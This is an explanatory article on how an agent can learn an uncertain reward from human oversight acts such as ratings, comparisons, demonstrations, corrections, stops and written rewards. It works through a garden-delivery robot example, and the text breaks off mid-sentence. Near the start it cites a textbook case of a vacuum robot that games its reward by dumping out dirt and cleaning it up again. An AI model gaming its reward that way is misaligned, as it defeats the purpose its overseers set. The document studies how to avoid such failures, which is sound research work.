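# Learning an uncertain reward from human oversight, and comparing what different oversight activities reveal

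## An agent that does not know its reward

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, infers what people want from how they behave, usually towards the agent itself. The agent might steer a robot, play a game or answer questions. Designers normally give an agent its goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state, action or course of behaviour, and the agent tries to maximise the total. In reward learning, the agent isn't given this function. Instead, it assigns probabilities to several candidate functions and revises them whenever someone rates its work, shows it how to do the job or switches it off. These are examples of oversight activities, which are anything a person does in supervising an agent that can provide evidence about the reward. Oversight activities differ in how much they reveal and how much of a burden they place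 on the person.

Few tasks outside games come with a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that ordering food or running a business has no ready-made reward function, because the objective is available only through the user's intentions. Writing a reward function by hand is risky. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a standard textbook's example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping out the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

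### The decision process

A delivery robot is at a gate with a parcel for the house. It can reach the door by a short route across the garden or a longer one along the road around it. The robot can see the ground clearly, but it doesn't know whether the owner would mind it driving across the garden.

The usual model of such a situation is a Markov decision process. A state is everything about the present that bears on what happens next, such as where the robot is and whether it still has the parcel. In each state the agent picks an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of every possible next state. The reward function scores what happens, a discount factor makes later reward count for less, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In one line:

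M = (S, A, T, R, γ), with a policy π : S → A

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T the transition rule, R the reward function and γ the discount factor. A run through the process, from a start to an end, is a trajectory. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect by following it.

The difficulty of the problem depends on what the agent can observe of R. If the designer supplies R along with the rest of the problem, finding the best policy requires only computation, and efficient planning methods exist. If the agent starts without R but receives its value after every action, it can learn by trial and error. For example, the robot crosses the garden once, receives a low reward, and takes the road from then on. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, which Leike and colleagues treat as a special case of interaction with a user, where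 the user provides a number at every step.

Now suppose the robot never receives its reward. It could cross the garden a hundred times and learn exactly how far its wheels sink, but it still wouldn't know whether the owner minds. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) makes the general point that an agent with unlimited data can learn how its environment works, but can't learn the goal without some assumption about how goals and behaviour are related. Only what people do gives the agent evidence about the reward. Learning from oversight deals with this case, and what the agent learns depends heavily on the assumption that links behaviour to goals.

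### Averaging over reward hypotheses

A reward hypothesis, written θ, is a candidate for the true reward function. The agent starts with a prior, P(θ), which is its probability for each hypothesis before it sees any evidence, and uses Bayes' rule to update this to a posterior, P(θ | D), after seeing evidence D. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability that the human would have produced D if θ were true. Calculating that probability requires a model of the human, and each oversight activity needs its own version of the model.

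Two hypotheses are enough for the robot at the gate: either the owner minds if it crosses, or she does not. Going round is worth 0 under both. Crossing is worth +1 if she does not mind, because it saves time, and −2 if she does. The robot starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/2.

Its aim is to choose the policy with the highest value averaged over the posterior:

maximise over π: Σ_θ P(θ | D) · V(π; θ)

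where V(π; θ) is the value of policy π if θ is the true reward. Daniel Dewey had suggested something close to this in 2011, an agent that considers all possible utility functions weighted by their probabilities, as LessWrong's *value learning* page recounts. At the gate there is no evidence yet, so the prior does duty for the posterior. Crossing averages ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −½, going round averages 0, and the robot takes the road.

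A robot that was certain that crossing cost exactly ½ would have done the same, and this holds in general. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best policy under a distribution over rewards is the best policy for the mean reward function. The proof is short. Fix a policy. Its value is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it visits, V(π; θ) = Σ_s w_π(s) · R_θ(s), where the weight w_π(s) is the expected, discounted number of visits to state s. The weights depend on the policy and the transition rule and not at all on the reward. The average over hypotheses can therefore move inside the sum:

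Σ_θ P(θ | D) · V(π; θ) = Σ_s w_π(s) · [ Σ_θ P(θ | D) · R_θ(s) ]

The term in square brackets is the mean reward of state s under the posterior. No other feature of the posterior, such as how far apart the hypotheses lie, affects the decision.

An agent that will get no more evidence about its reward, and cares only about the expected total, behaves the same whether it keeps a whole distribution over possible rewards or only the mean. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make such an agent more careful.

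Without the first condition, the two robots can behave differently. Suppose the owner is at the window and the robot can wait for her to nod. The nod gives no useful information to a robot that is certain of the −½. The uncertain robot can cross if she nods and go round if she doesn't, a policy that the calculation above did not include. The spread between hypotheses now matters because it determines how much the robot's plan could improve.

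The other condition concerns risk. Suppose the evidence has raised the probability that the owner does not mind to 0.8. Crossing then has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, so a robot that maximizes expected value crosses. A robot that ranks its options by their worst hypothesis still goes round, because crossing could yield −2 and going round yields 0. The robot is this cautious only if someone chooses to replace the expected-value objective with a different one. Hadfield-Menell makes that choice in a planner that treats a designer's written reward as evidence and then avoids risk over the resulting posterior, so that the robot keeps away from situations the designer did not consider.

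Averaging rewards across hypotheses also requires a common unit. If the harm to the garden is −½ instead of −2, the hypothesis still ranks the two routes the same way, but at even odds crossing now averages +¼, so the robot drives over the flowers. If a human reveals only which route she prefers, the robot can't tell which of the two numbers is right.

### What the human can do

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, survey the kinds of behaviour from which researchers have tried to learn rewards, and interpret each one as a choice that the human makes from some set of options. Their survey also takes in spoken instructions and even the state in which people leave a room. The activities that matter most for supervising an agent are these:

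| Activity | What the human does | At the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives a piece of behaviour a score, or just a plus or a minus | The owner gives the crossing two stars out of five |
| Comparison | Looks at two trajectories and picks the better one | She watches recordings of both routes and picks the road |
| Demonstration | Performs the task, or steers the agent through it | She walks from the gate to the door by the road |
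| Correction | Changes the agent's course while it is acting | She pushes the robot off the flower bed and lets it carry on |
| Stop | Halts the agent or switches it off | She presses the off button at the edge of the grass |
| Written reward | Writes down a reward function, which the agent treats as evidence | She types in a penalty for every broken stem |
| Reviews of differing care | Judges the same behaviour at a glance or after close inspection | She looks out of the window, or goes out and checks the bed |

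An ordinary reinforcement learner receives a number after every action, and that number is the reward by definition. A rating looks similar, but a person chooses it for her own reasons. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people reward and punish a robot according to how well it did relative to what they expected. A positive rating may then mean only that the robot did better than last time.

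Not all of these acts are meant to communicate. The owner demonstrates a route to teach the agent, but she lunges for the off button to save her flowers. Jeon and colleagues would say that lunging still reveals information about the reward. A written reward is unusual because it is meant to be complete. Jeon and colleagues treat it as reliable only in the environments where the designer tested it, and as one more piece of evidence elsewhere.

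The last row needs no new theory. Jeon and colleagues let types of feedback differ in reliability and in how much human time they take, so we can model a glance and an inspection as separate activities, with the glance being quicker but less reliable. Choosing between them is then a decision about how to use the reviewer's time.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Demonstration is the oldest of these activities as a formal source of rewards. Reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour, and in 1998 Stuart Russell proposed the reverse, inferring the reward from an expert's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. But the set is large, and early methods picked one function from it by a rule of thumb.

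Ramachandran and Amir keep the whole set of reward functions that could explain the expert's behaviour and assign probabilities to them. In their example, a world has four states, and the expert keeps steering back to one of them. From there, chance leads either back to the same state or to one of two others. A high reward at any of these three states would explain the behaviour, and the policy alone doesn't reveal which one has it. They therefore start with a prior over reward functions, treat each of the expert's actions as evidence, and compute a posterior. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise reward and follows a fixed policy, but may make mistakes. The prior can include what the designer knows about the task, such as that most states carry almost no reward or that a few are goals. One of Ng and Russell's methods is a special case that finds the most probable reward function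 under one such prior when the expert makes no mistakes.

The exact posterior is too complicated to write down, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. On random decision processes of 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's method and led to better policies. The experts in these tests were deliberately imperfect programs, not people.

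### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

So far, the agent has only watched an expert going about her own task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified two problems with this setup. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward it infers from a person's morning routine will try to get coffee for itself, when it should help her get hers. This is easy to fix by defining the robot's objective as the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second, deeper problem is that making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee, and a person who knew the robot was learning from her would do it differently.

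Their alternative is a game for two players, a human and a robot. The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a reward parameter θ from a distribution that both players know. The human sees θ, but the robot does not. At every step, both see the current state and act, and each sees what the other did. They share a reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, their two actions and θ. The robot's policy may depend on the history of states and actions but not on the rewards, so the robot can learn about θ only from the human's actions. When they play well, the human teaches and the robot learns without being instructed to, because doing so raises their shared reward.

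A toy problem about office supplies shows the incentive. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends. If θ = 0.49, staples are slightly better. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas a human who ignores the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

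During its own turn the robot has no more evidence to come, so it acts on the mean θ, which is the averaging result again. (Mean θ and mean reward coincide here because the reward is linear in θ. They need not otherwise.)

The same paper tests the idea on a simulated grid with 500 random reward functions. The robot has less regret, meaning it loses less true reward by following the reward it learned, when the demonstrator tours several areas of high reward than when the demonstrator goes straight to the best spot and stays there. The touring demonstrator was an algorithm that had a model of how the robot would interpret its demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players to follow a coordinated plan is infeasible when one of them is a person.

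The other obstacle was solving the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that it reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, in which the two players' choices need to depend only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, but the reduced problem was still very large. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation needed by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. Most authors now call these games assistance games. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops the assumption in earlier analyses that both players see the full state of the world.

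For years, examples of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to house-building in Minecraft, where the assistant does not know which of more than 10^400 possible structures the human has in mind. A simulated human working alone finished about 71% of the structure with 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant's help, it finished about 80% with 158, and real players also needed significantly fewer actions. For repeated assistance games, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give efficient learning methods that approach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint policy's reward, and prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

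## How an act of oversight becomes evidence

To update on something the owner did, the robot needs the probability that she would do it under each reward hypothesis. Jeon and colleagues get this probability for every activity from a single model, called reward-rational choice. It assumes that the human is more likely to choose an option if it brings more true reward.

### From a choice to a posterior

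Interpreting an act of oversight starts with what the person could have done instead. When the robot shows the owner recordings of two routes, her options are the two recordings. When she presses the off button, nobody has listed her options, but she could have left the button alone, so leaving it alone counts as one. Jeon and colleagues call such an unlisted set of options implicit.

A reward function scores trajectories, but a button press or a sentence isn't a trajectory. The model therefore needs a grounding, ψ, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, either one trajectory or a probability distribution over several.

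The probability that the human chooses option c from the set C is then

P(c | θ) = exp(β · R_θ(ψ(c))) / Σ_{c′ in C} exp(β · R_θ(ψ(c′)))

where R_θ(ψ(c)) is the reward, under hypothesis θ, of the behaviour that c stands for (the average reward, if there are several trajectories). The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the choice follows the reward. At β = 0 the human picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time. Bayes' rule turns the choice into an update:

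P(θ | c) ∝ P(c | θ) · P(θ)

Suppose the flower bed is now in bloom, so the shortcut across it is worth +2 if the owner doesn't mind and −10 if she does. Going round is still worth 0, and the prior is still one half. The robot asks which route she would like it to take, and it assumes β = 0.5. If she doesn't mind, she answers "shortcut" with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 2.718 / 3.718 ≈ 0.731. If she minds, that probability is exp(−5) / (exp(−5) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.007.

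| Answer | Probability if she doesn't mind | Probability if she minds | Posterior that she doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" | 0.731 | 0.007 | 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.007) ≈ 0.99 |
| "Round" | 0.269 | 0.993 | 0.269 / (0.269 + 0.993) ≈ 0.21 |

The equal priors cancel, so the last column depends only on the two probabilities to its left. An owner who answers "shortcut" almost certainly doesn't mind, while "round" leaves about one chance in five that she wouldn't mind. "Shortcut" is stronger evidence because an owner who minds would lose 10 by naming it and hardly ever does so. An owner who doesn't mind loses only 2 by naming the road, and at this β she does so more than a quarter of the time.

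With β = 0, either answer would have left the robot's probability at one half. With a very large β, "round" would have ruled out the hypothesis that she doesn't mind. In that limit the formula becomes a constraint that the chosen option brings at least as much reward as every other option, and any hypothesis that breaks it is ruled out. The designer usually has to assume a value for β, and if it is too high, the robot will draw conclusions that are too strong.

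### Why the formula is exponential

Many formulas would make better options more likely to be chosen. Jeon and colleagues derive this one from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the human's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. This average alone doesn't determine how likely she is to choose each option. The principle of maximum entropy is to take the most spread-out distribution that the known facts allow, so that the model contains no further assumptions about her.

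Write r(c) for the reward of option c and p(c) for the probability that she chooses it. The problem is to

maximise −Σ_c p(c) · log p(c), subject to Σ_c p(c) · r(c) = r_max − ε and Σ_c p(c) = 1

Give the first constraint a multiplier β and the second a multiplier μ, and set the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero:

−log p(c) − 1 + β · r(c) + μ = 0, and so p(c) ∝ exp(β · r(c))

So β is the multiplier on the constraint on her shortfall. Because the expected reward always rises with β, each ε corresponds to exactly one β. An ε close to zero gives a very large β. An ε equal to what she would lose by choosing at random gives β = 0, and a larger ε gives a negative β, which describes a person who tends to pick the bad options.

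This argument supports the shape of the formula for each reward function separately, but it doesn't justify the assumption, made by the robot in the garden, that β is the same under every hypothesis. With β = 0.5, an owner who doesn't mind falls short of her best option by 0.54 on average, and one who minds falls short by 0.07. If the robot had assumed the same average shortfall for both, it would have needed two values of β and reached somewhat different posteriors.

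*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 critique of how researchers model human choice, lists other grounds for the formula. One is a model of a chooser who must spend energy to find out which option is best. Another is Luce's choice axiom, which states that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. The paper also points out that rival models are just as plausible. In a random-utility model, for example, a person always chooses the option they value most, but random noise shifts those values.

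Luce's axiom causes trouble when options are near copies of each other. Suppose the robot counts the path to the left of the birdbath and the path to its right as two different shortcuts. An owner who doesn't mind now has two good options besides the road, so her probability of answering "round" falls from 0.269 to 1 / (1 + 2 × 2.718) ≈ 0.155. The same answer then lowers the probability that she doesn't mind to 0.14 instead of 0.21, even though nothing about the owner has changed. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set of options is risky for this kind of reason, because the robot never sees the set and may get it wrong.

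### Options and groundings

Applying the model to a new activity means specifying the options and the grounding. Jeon and colleagues do this for all the activities below.

| Activity | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the human could have performed | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push she could have given | The robot's planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
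| Stop | Press the button, or leave it alone | Halting on the spot, or carrying on as planned |
| Reward or punishment | Plus or minus | Plus: what the robot did. Minus: what she had expected it to do |
| Instruction | Every instruction she might have given | All the trajectories that fit the words, each equally likely |
| Written reward | Every reward function she might have written | What the robot does with that function where she tested it |

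Comparison is the simplest case, and its formula is the most widely used. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), this formula is the standard model of how people compare language model outputs. Developers normally keep β at one fixed value that represents the overall noise in people's answers. The paper's method instead gives each comparison its own β, which is lower where the researchers expect a bias to have made the answer less reliable.

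When there are only two routes, demonstrating one is the same choice as picking it in a comparison. If the owner walks to the door by the road, the robot updates to 0.21 again. Most tasks, though, have a huge number of possible demonstrations. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that the formula is often unusable as it stands, because the sum in the denominator runs over a large and possibly infinite set.

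One way round this is to break the demonstration into steps. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, follow Ramachandran and Amir in treating each action as a separate choice among the actions available in that state. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) does the same. The probability of the whole demonstration is a product:

P(ξ | θ) = Π_t [ exp(β · Q_θ(s_t, a_t)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q_θ(s_t, b)) ]

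Here ξ is the trajectory, and Q_θ(s, a) is the total reward, under θ, of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Each sum now covers only a few actions. But the robot has to solve or approximate a planning problem to get Q_θ for each hypothesis it considers.

A push happens at a single moment, so a correction needs a grounding that turns it into a whole path. Jeon and colleagues take the robot's planned path, hold its two ends in place, and find the closest path that passes through the position to which the human pushed the robot. Their measure of distance couples neighbouring moments, so the whole path bends smoothly. The robot then compares this path with the ones that other pushes would have produced. If the human instead supplies an improved trajectory, the correction is simply a comparison between her trajectory and the robot's.

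Because people mark a robot against their expectations, Jeon and colleagues ground a minus in the trajectory that the human had expected, which the robot may never have observed. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, had earlier treated the labels "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. If the teacher's labels are correct with probability C, and an action has collected Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is a good one is

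C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this comes to 0.94. Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher, and compared it with an agent that added the labels to its reward. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the reward of an agent without a teacher and 1 is the most reward the game allows. When the teacher labelled every move correctly, their method scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the labels to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labelled half the moves and got 80% of them right, their method scored 0.22 in Frogger, compared with 0.05 for the other agent, but there was no clear difference in Pac-Man. Both agents also received the game's own reward, so these results compare ways of interpreting labels and don't show how well an agent could learn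 a reward from labels alone.

Ratings with several grades fit the model less well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) grounds every score in the trajectory that the human is rating, so one star and five stars stand for the same trajectory. The choice formula then makes them equally likely and the robot learns nothing from the difference, so ratings need a separate rule. Baur and colleagues assume that the human has a noisy impression of the trajectory's total reward and that cut-off points divide the possible impressions into grades. The cut-offs need not be evenly spaced, since the step from four stars to five may be larger than from two to three.

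An instruction's probability depends on how well its trajectories score on average, and the denominator compares that score with those of the other instructions the owner might have given. "Don't drive over the flowers" is consistent with staying at the gate all day, and a robot that took the words literally might do that. But if staying at the gate were best, "stay there" would score higher, because it fits only that behaviour, and the owner would be unlikely to mention the flowers. So when she does mention them, the robot can infer that she still wants her parcel. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues note that their version of it is equivalent to a standard model in that field.

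### Why a stop is a comparison

A press of the off button looks like very thin evidence, and a reward function has no entry for "being off". Jeon and colleagues ask what each option would lead to. If the owner presses the button at time t, the robot stays where it is until the end of the task. If she leaves the button alone, it finishes the trajectory it had planned. The stop is then a comparison between these two trajectories:

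P(stop | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [R_θ(halt) − R_θ(carry on)]))

The two trajectories are identical up to time t. If a trajectory's total reward is the sum of its rewards at each step, the shared part cancels in the difference, so under this model the stop is evidence only about rewards after time t.

Say the robot has reached the edge of the flower bed, and halting there is worth 0 under both hypotheses. Letting it continue is worth +2 if the owner doesn't mind and −10 if she does. These are the same numbers as in the question about the route, so a stop lowers the probability that she doesn't mind to 0.21, and leaving the button alone raises it to 0.99. Leaving the button alone is strong evidence provided that she was watching and could have reached it. If she was out, she made no choice, and the robot should not update.

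People also stop a machine because of what it has already done. Baur and colleagues model this by adding up the robot's mistakes. The mistake at each step, Δ_θ(s_t, a_t), is the difference in Q_θ between the best action and the one the robot took. The chance that the human intervenes at step τ, if she has not done so already, is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ_{t ≤ τ} ρ^(τ−t) · Δ_θ(s_t, a_t))

where a larger λ means a less patient human, and ρ, if it is below 1, makes older mistakes count for less. The two models can disagree about the same act. If the robot has driven through the flowers and has only paving ahead of it when the owner hits the button, Jeon and colleagues' formula gives the robot no evidence about flowers, and Baur and colleagues' formula gives it a good deal. Which is right depends on the person. Someone who is preventing damage acts more like the first model, and someone who has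 run out of patience acts more like the second.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how a robot can treat a written reward function as evidence. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects the robot to encounter grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that works well for both. But the robot also encounters lava, which her function doesn't penalise, so if it maximises the function as written, it will drive into the lava.

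They assume that a designer is likely to write a given function to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by her true reward, in the training environment, meaning the situations she had in mind. To put this in symbols, describe each trajectory by a list of features, such as the number of steps on grass, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them. Let w be the true weights and w̃ the weights she wrote. Let φ(w̃) be the average features that the robot collects in the training environment when it follows w̃. Then

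P(w̃ | w) = exp(β · w·φ(w̃)) / Σ_{w′} exp(β · w·φ(w′))

where the sum runs over all the weights she might have written. This is the choice formula again, with training behaviour as the grounding.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero for every set of weights in the formula. The true weight on lava is therefore always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the probability that Alice wrote w̃. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot remains as unsure about the lava weight as it was at the start, however carefully Alice tuned the other weights.

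In the garden example, suppose the owner tests her robot on a paved drive and writes a reward of +2 for quick delivery that doesn't mention flowers. She would have written the same reward whether or not she cares about the flowers, so the probability that she cares stays at one half. A robot that takes the reward literally expects +2 from the shortcut and takes it, while one that treats the reward as evidence expects ½ × 2 + ½ × (−10) = −4 and goes round.

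Averaging is enough here only because the prior already included a large possible loss. If the prior on lava were symmetric around zero, the average would be zero, and a robot that planned for the average would treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore pair the inference with a cautious planner, which draws samples from the posterior and scores each step of a path using the sample that gives that step the lowest reward. The samples need a common zero point, because adding a constant to a hypothesis doesn't change the posterior but can change which hypothesis looks worst. In their trials, the planner worked best when they gave the average features from training a reward of zero, which makes familiar behaviour the default.

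The posterior is hard to compute because the sum in the denominator covers every function the designer might have written, and the robot has to plan a route for each one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states that the method assumes this set of functions is known. One shortcut is to sum over a random sample of the functions. The other is to plan with the written function in the training environment, treat the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations from the designer, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The number of demonstrations, β, increases with how skilled the robot assumes the designer to be.

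The experiment used grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot's path touched lava, and compared their method with a robot that took the written reward literally. They set up four versions:

- In the simplest, the robot has a feature for lava, but the training map gave no evidence about its weight.
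- In the second, two sensors agree about every kind of terrain in training. On the test map, lava looks like the target to one of them and like grass to the other, so a robot that trusts only the wrong sensor heads for the lava.
- In the third, the robot has no feature for lava and sees only 50 raw measurements per square. The written reward is a linear fit to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains.
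- The fourth is like the third, except that a classifier first sorts each square into dirt, grass or target.

The robot that treated the reward as evidence touched lava less often than the literal robot in the first two versions, and the same was broadly true in the third. The fourth version was much harder for every method, for different reasons. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. The robot that treated the reward as evidence did worse because the training behaviour now depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements. It had to find a reward function that matched this behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it.

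These results support the inference and the cautious planner together, but they don't show how much each contributed, because the comparison was with a literal robot. The designers were also simulated, and the model treats their errors as independent, when a real designer may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The robot's features must also be able to express the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its colour values, where probably no weighted sum would come close to the true reward. And the planner avoids everything unfamiliar, including things that would be valuable, such as a pot of gold.

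### Combining several acts

Once every act has a probability under each hypothesis, combining them is simple. If the acts are independent given the true reward, their probabilities multiply:

P(c_1, …, c_n | θ) = Π_i P(c_i | θ)

Each factor can have its own options, grounding and β, so a demonstration, a shove and a press of the off button can all give evidence about the same reward. In the garden example, the easiest way to combine answers is to multiply odds. "Shortcut" multiplies the odds that the owner doesn't mind by 0.731 / 0.0067 ≈ 109, and "round" multiplies them by 0.269 / 0.993 ≈ 0.27. If she gives each answer once, in either order, even odds become 109 × 0.27 ≈ 30 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. If she answers "round" twice, even odds become a probability of 0.07. But if she repeats an answer only because she remembers giving it, the second answer is not independent of the first,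 and the robot should not count it again.

In earlier work on mixed feedback, researchers often trained a separate model for each type of feedback or added error terms with weights set by hand. Baur and colleagues multiply the probabilities instead, so the model of each activity determines how much weight that activity gets. They cannot compute the posterior exactly, so they approximate it with neural networks.

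The same rule applies when a designer writes several reward functions. A single reward function is hard to balance across many situations, because a change that fixes one can spoil another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate function for each environment and treats each one as an observation of the same true reward. Hadfield-Menell gives the posterior as the prior times one inverse-reward-design factor per environment. Ratner and colleagues report that this approach is easier for designers and leads to better performance.

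Jeon and colleagues combine three kinds of feedback in an example where a robot arm must balance efficiency against distance from a person and from a table. They start with 1,371 candidate reward functions and treat each piece of feedback as a hard constraint. The designer first writes a reward function that produces the right motion in two training scenes. Many candidates remain, and in two new scenes some of them bring the arm too close to the person or produce other bad paths. Next, the robot shows a path that stays needlessly close to the table, and the human improves it and then compares two trajectories. The remaining candidates all produce the right motion in all four scenes. Because the feedback was chosen for illustration, the example shows that the three kinds of evidence can complement one another, but not how often they would in practice.

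### The choice of activity

Multiplying assumes that the type of feedback tells the robot nothing in itself. That is reasonable when the robot or its designer decides which type to use. It fails when the human has several types open to her, because then she has also chosen between them. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice, and they model it with the same formula one level up:

P(type i | θ) ∝ exp(β₀ · average reward, under θ, of what she would bring about with type i)

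The average is over the choices she would make within that type, and β₀ describes how well she chooses between types. The probability of the act is the probability of the type times the probability of the choice within it.

In the flower bed example, the owner might be able to either reach for the off button or push the robot. A push only moves it to a different line across the bed, so the outcome is still +2 or −10, as with the original plan. With β₀ = 0.5, she reaches for the button with probability 0.99 if she minds and 0.43 if she doesn't. She then presses it with probability 0.99 if she minds and 0.27 if she doesn't, as before. The overall probability that she stops the robot is therefore about 0.99 if she minds and 0.43 × 0.27 ≈ 0.12 if she doesn't. After a stop, the posterior probability that she doesn't mind is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.11, about half the 0.21 that the robot would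 have reached if the button had been her only option.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with a goal and lava, where a simulated human could correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava, so switching off was the sensible choice, and a robot that took the meta-choice into account became more certain that lava was bad. In the other, a correction was the better choice, and because the human didn't switch the robot off, it could infer that reaching the goal mattered to her. After either layout, this robot had less regret in new environments than one that ignored the meta-choice, and its advantage grew with β₀.

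The simulated human chose according to the same formula that the robot used to interpret her. Jeon and colleagues also tested the robot with wrong values of β₀, averaging over 50 random reward functions. When the human chose between types with some skill, the robot's beliefs stayed close to what they would have been with the right value. When she picked the type at random and the robot treated her pick as evidence, its beliefs were far off and its regret was high. They recommend that the robot not treat the choice of type as evidence when people choose badly between types. The formula also leaves out effort. The owner may have pressed the button only because it was closer than the robot. Jeon and colleagues note that one could add a term for effort.

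## Measuring the worth of an oversight activity

The robot can use reward-rational choice to update its beliefs about the reward after the owner has acted. When it is deciding whether to ask her a question, it doesn't yet know her answer, so it has to average over the possible answers. Two common measures do this. Information gain is how much uncertainty about the reward the robot can expect to lose, and value of information is how much extra reward it can expect to earn. The two measures can rank the same two questions in opposite orders.

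### Entropy and information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For an agent with probabilities P(θ) over its reward hypotheses, the entropy is

H(θ) = −Σ_θ P(θ) · log₂ P(θ)

and its unit is the bit. An agent that is certain has an entropy of 0. Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit and four give 2 bits, which is how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find the right one. Uneven probabilities give less. At 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

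Let E stand for evidence that has not arrived yet, such as the owner's answer, and e for each form it could take. The information gain, or mutual information, is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

I(θ; E) = H(θ) − Σ_e P(e) · H(θ | e)

Lindley's 1956 paper *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* derived a measure of this kind from Claude Shannon's work on communication and used it to compare experiments. The measure depends on the prior, so the same question may teach one agent a lot and another nothing.

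When the flower bed was in bloom, the robot asked the owner which route she wanted it to take. Crossing the bed was worth +2 if she didn't mind and −10 if she did. The robot initially assigned equal probability to the two cases, which is 1 bit of uncertainty.

| Answer | Probability of this answer | Posterior that she doesn't mind | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" | 0.369 | 0.99 | 0.07 bits |
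| "Round" | 0.631 | 0.21 | 0.75 bits |

The average entropy after the answer is 0.369 × 0.07 + 0.631 × 0.75 ≈ 0.50 bits, down from 1 bit, so the answer gives the robot about 0.50 bits of information on average. If the owner's answer were certain to be right, it would give the robot the full 1 bit.

A single answer can also leave the robot less sure. If the owner says "shortcut" and later "round", the probability that she doesn't mind drops from 0.99 to 0.97 and the entropy rises from 0.07 bits to 0.21. But the average entropy over all the possible answers can't be higher than the entropy before the question.

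### Value of information

Lindley's purpose was to gain knowledge about the world, and he said explicitly that it was not to reach decisions. For a robot at a gate, the decision is the whole point. Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a reissue of their book from 1961, applied utilities and personal probabilities to the economics of sampling, and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is another classic treatment. The value of information is the reward that the agent expects if it sees the evidence before choosing a policy, minus the reward that it expects if it chooses now:

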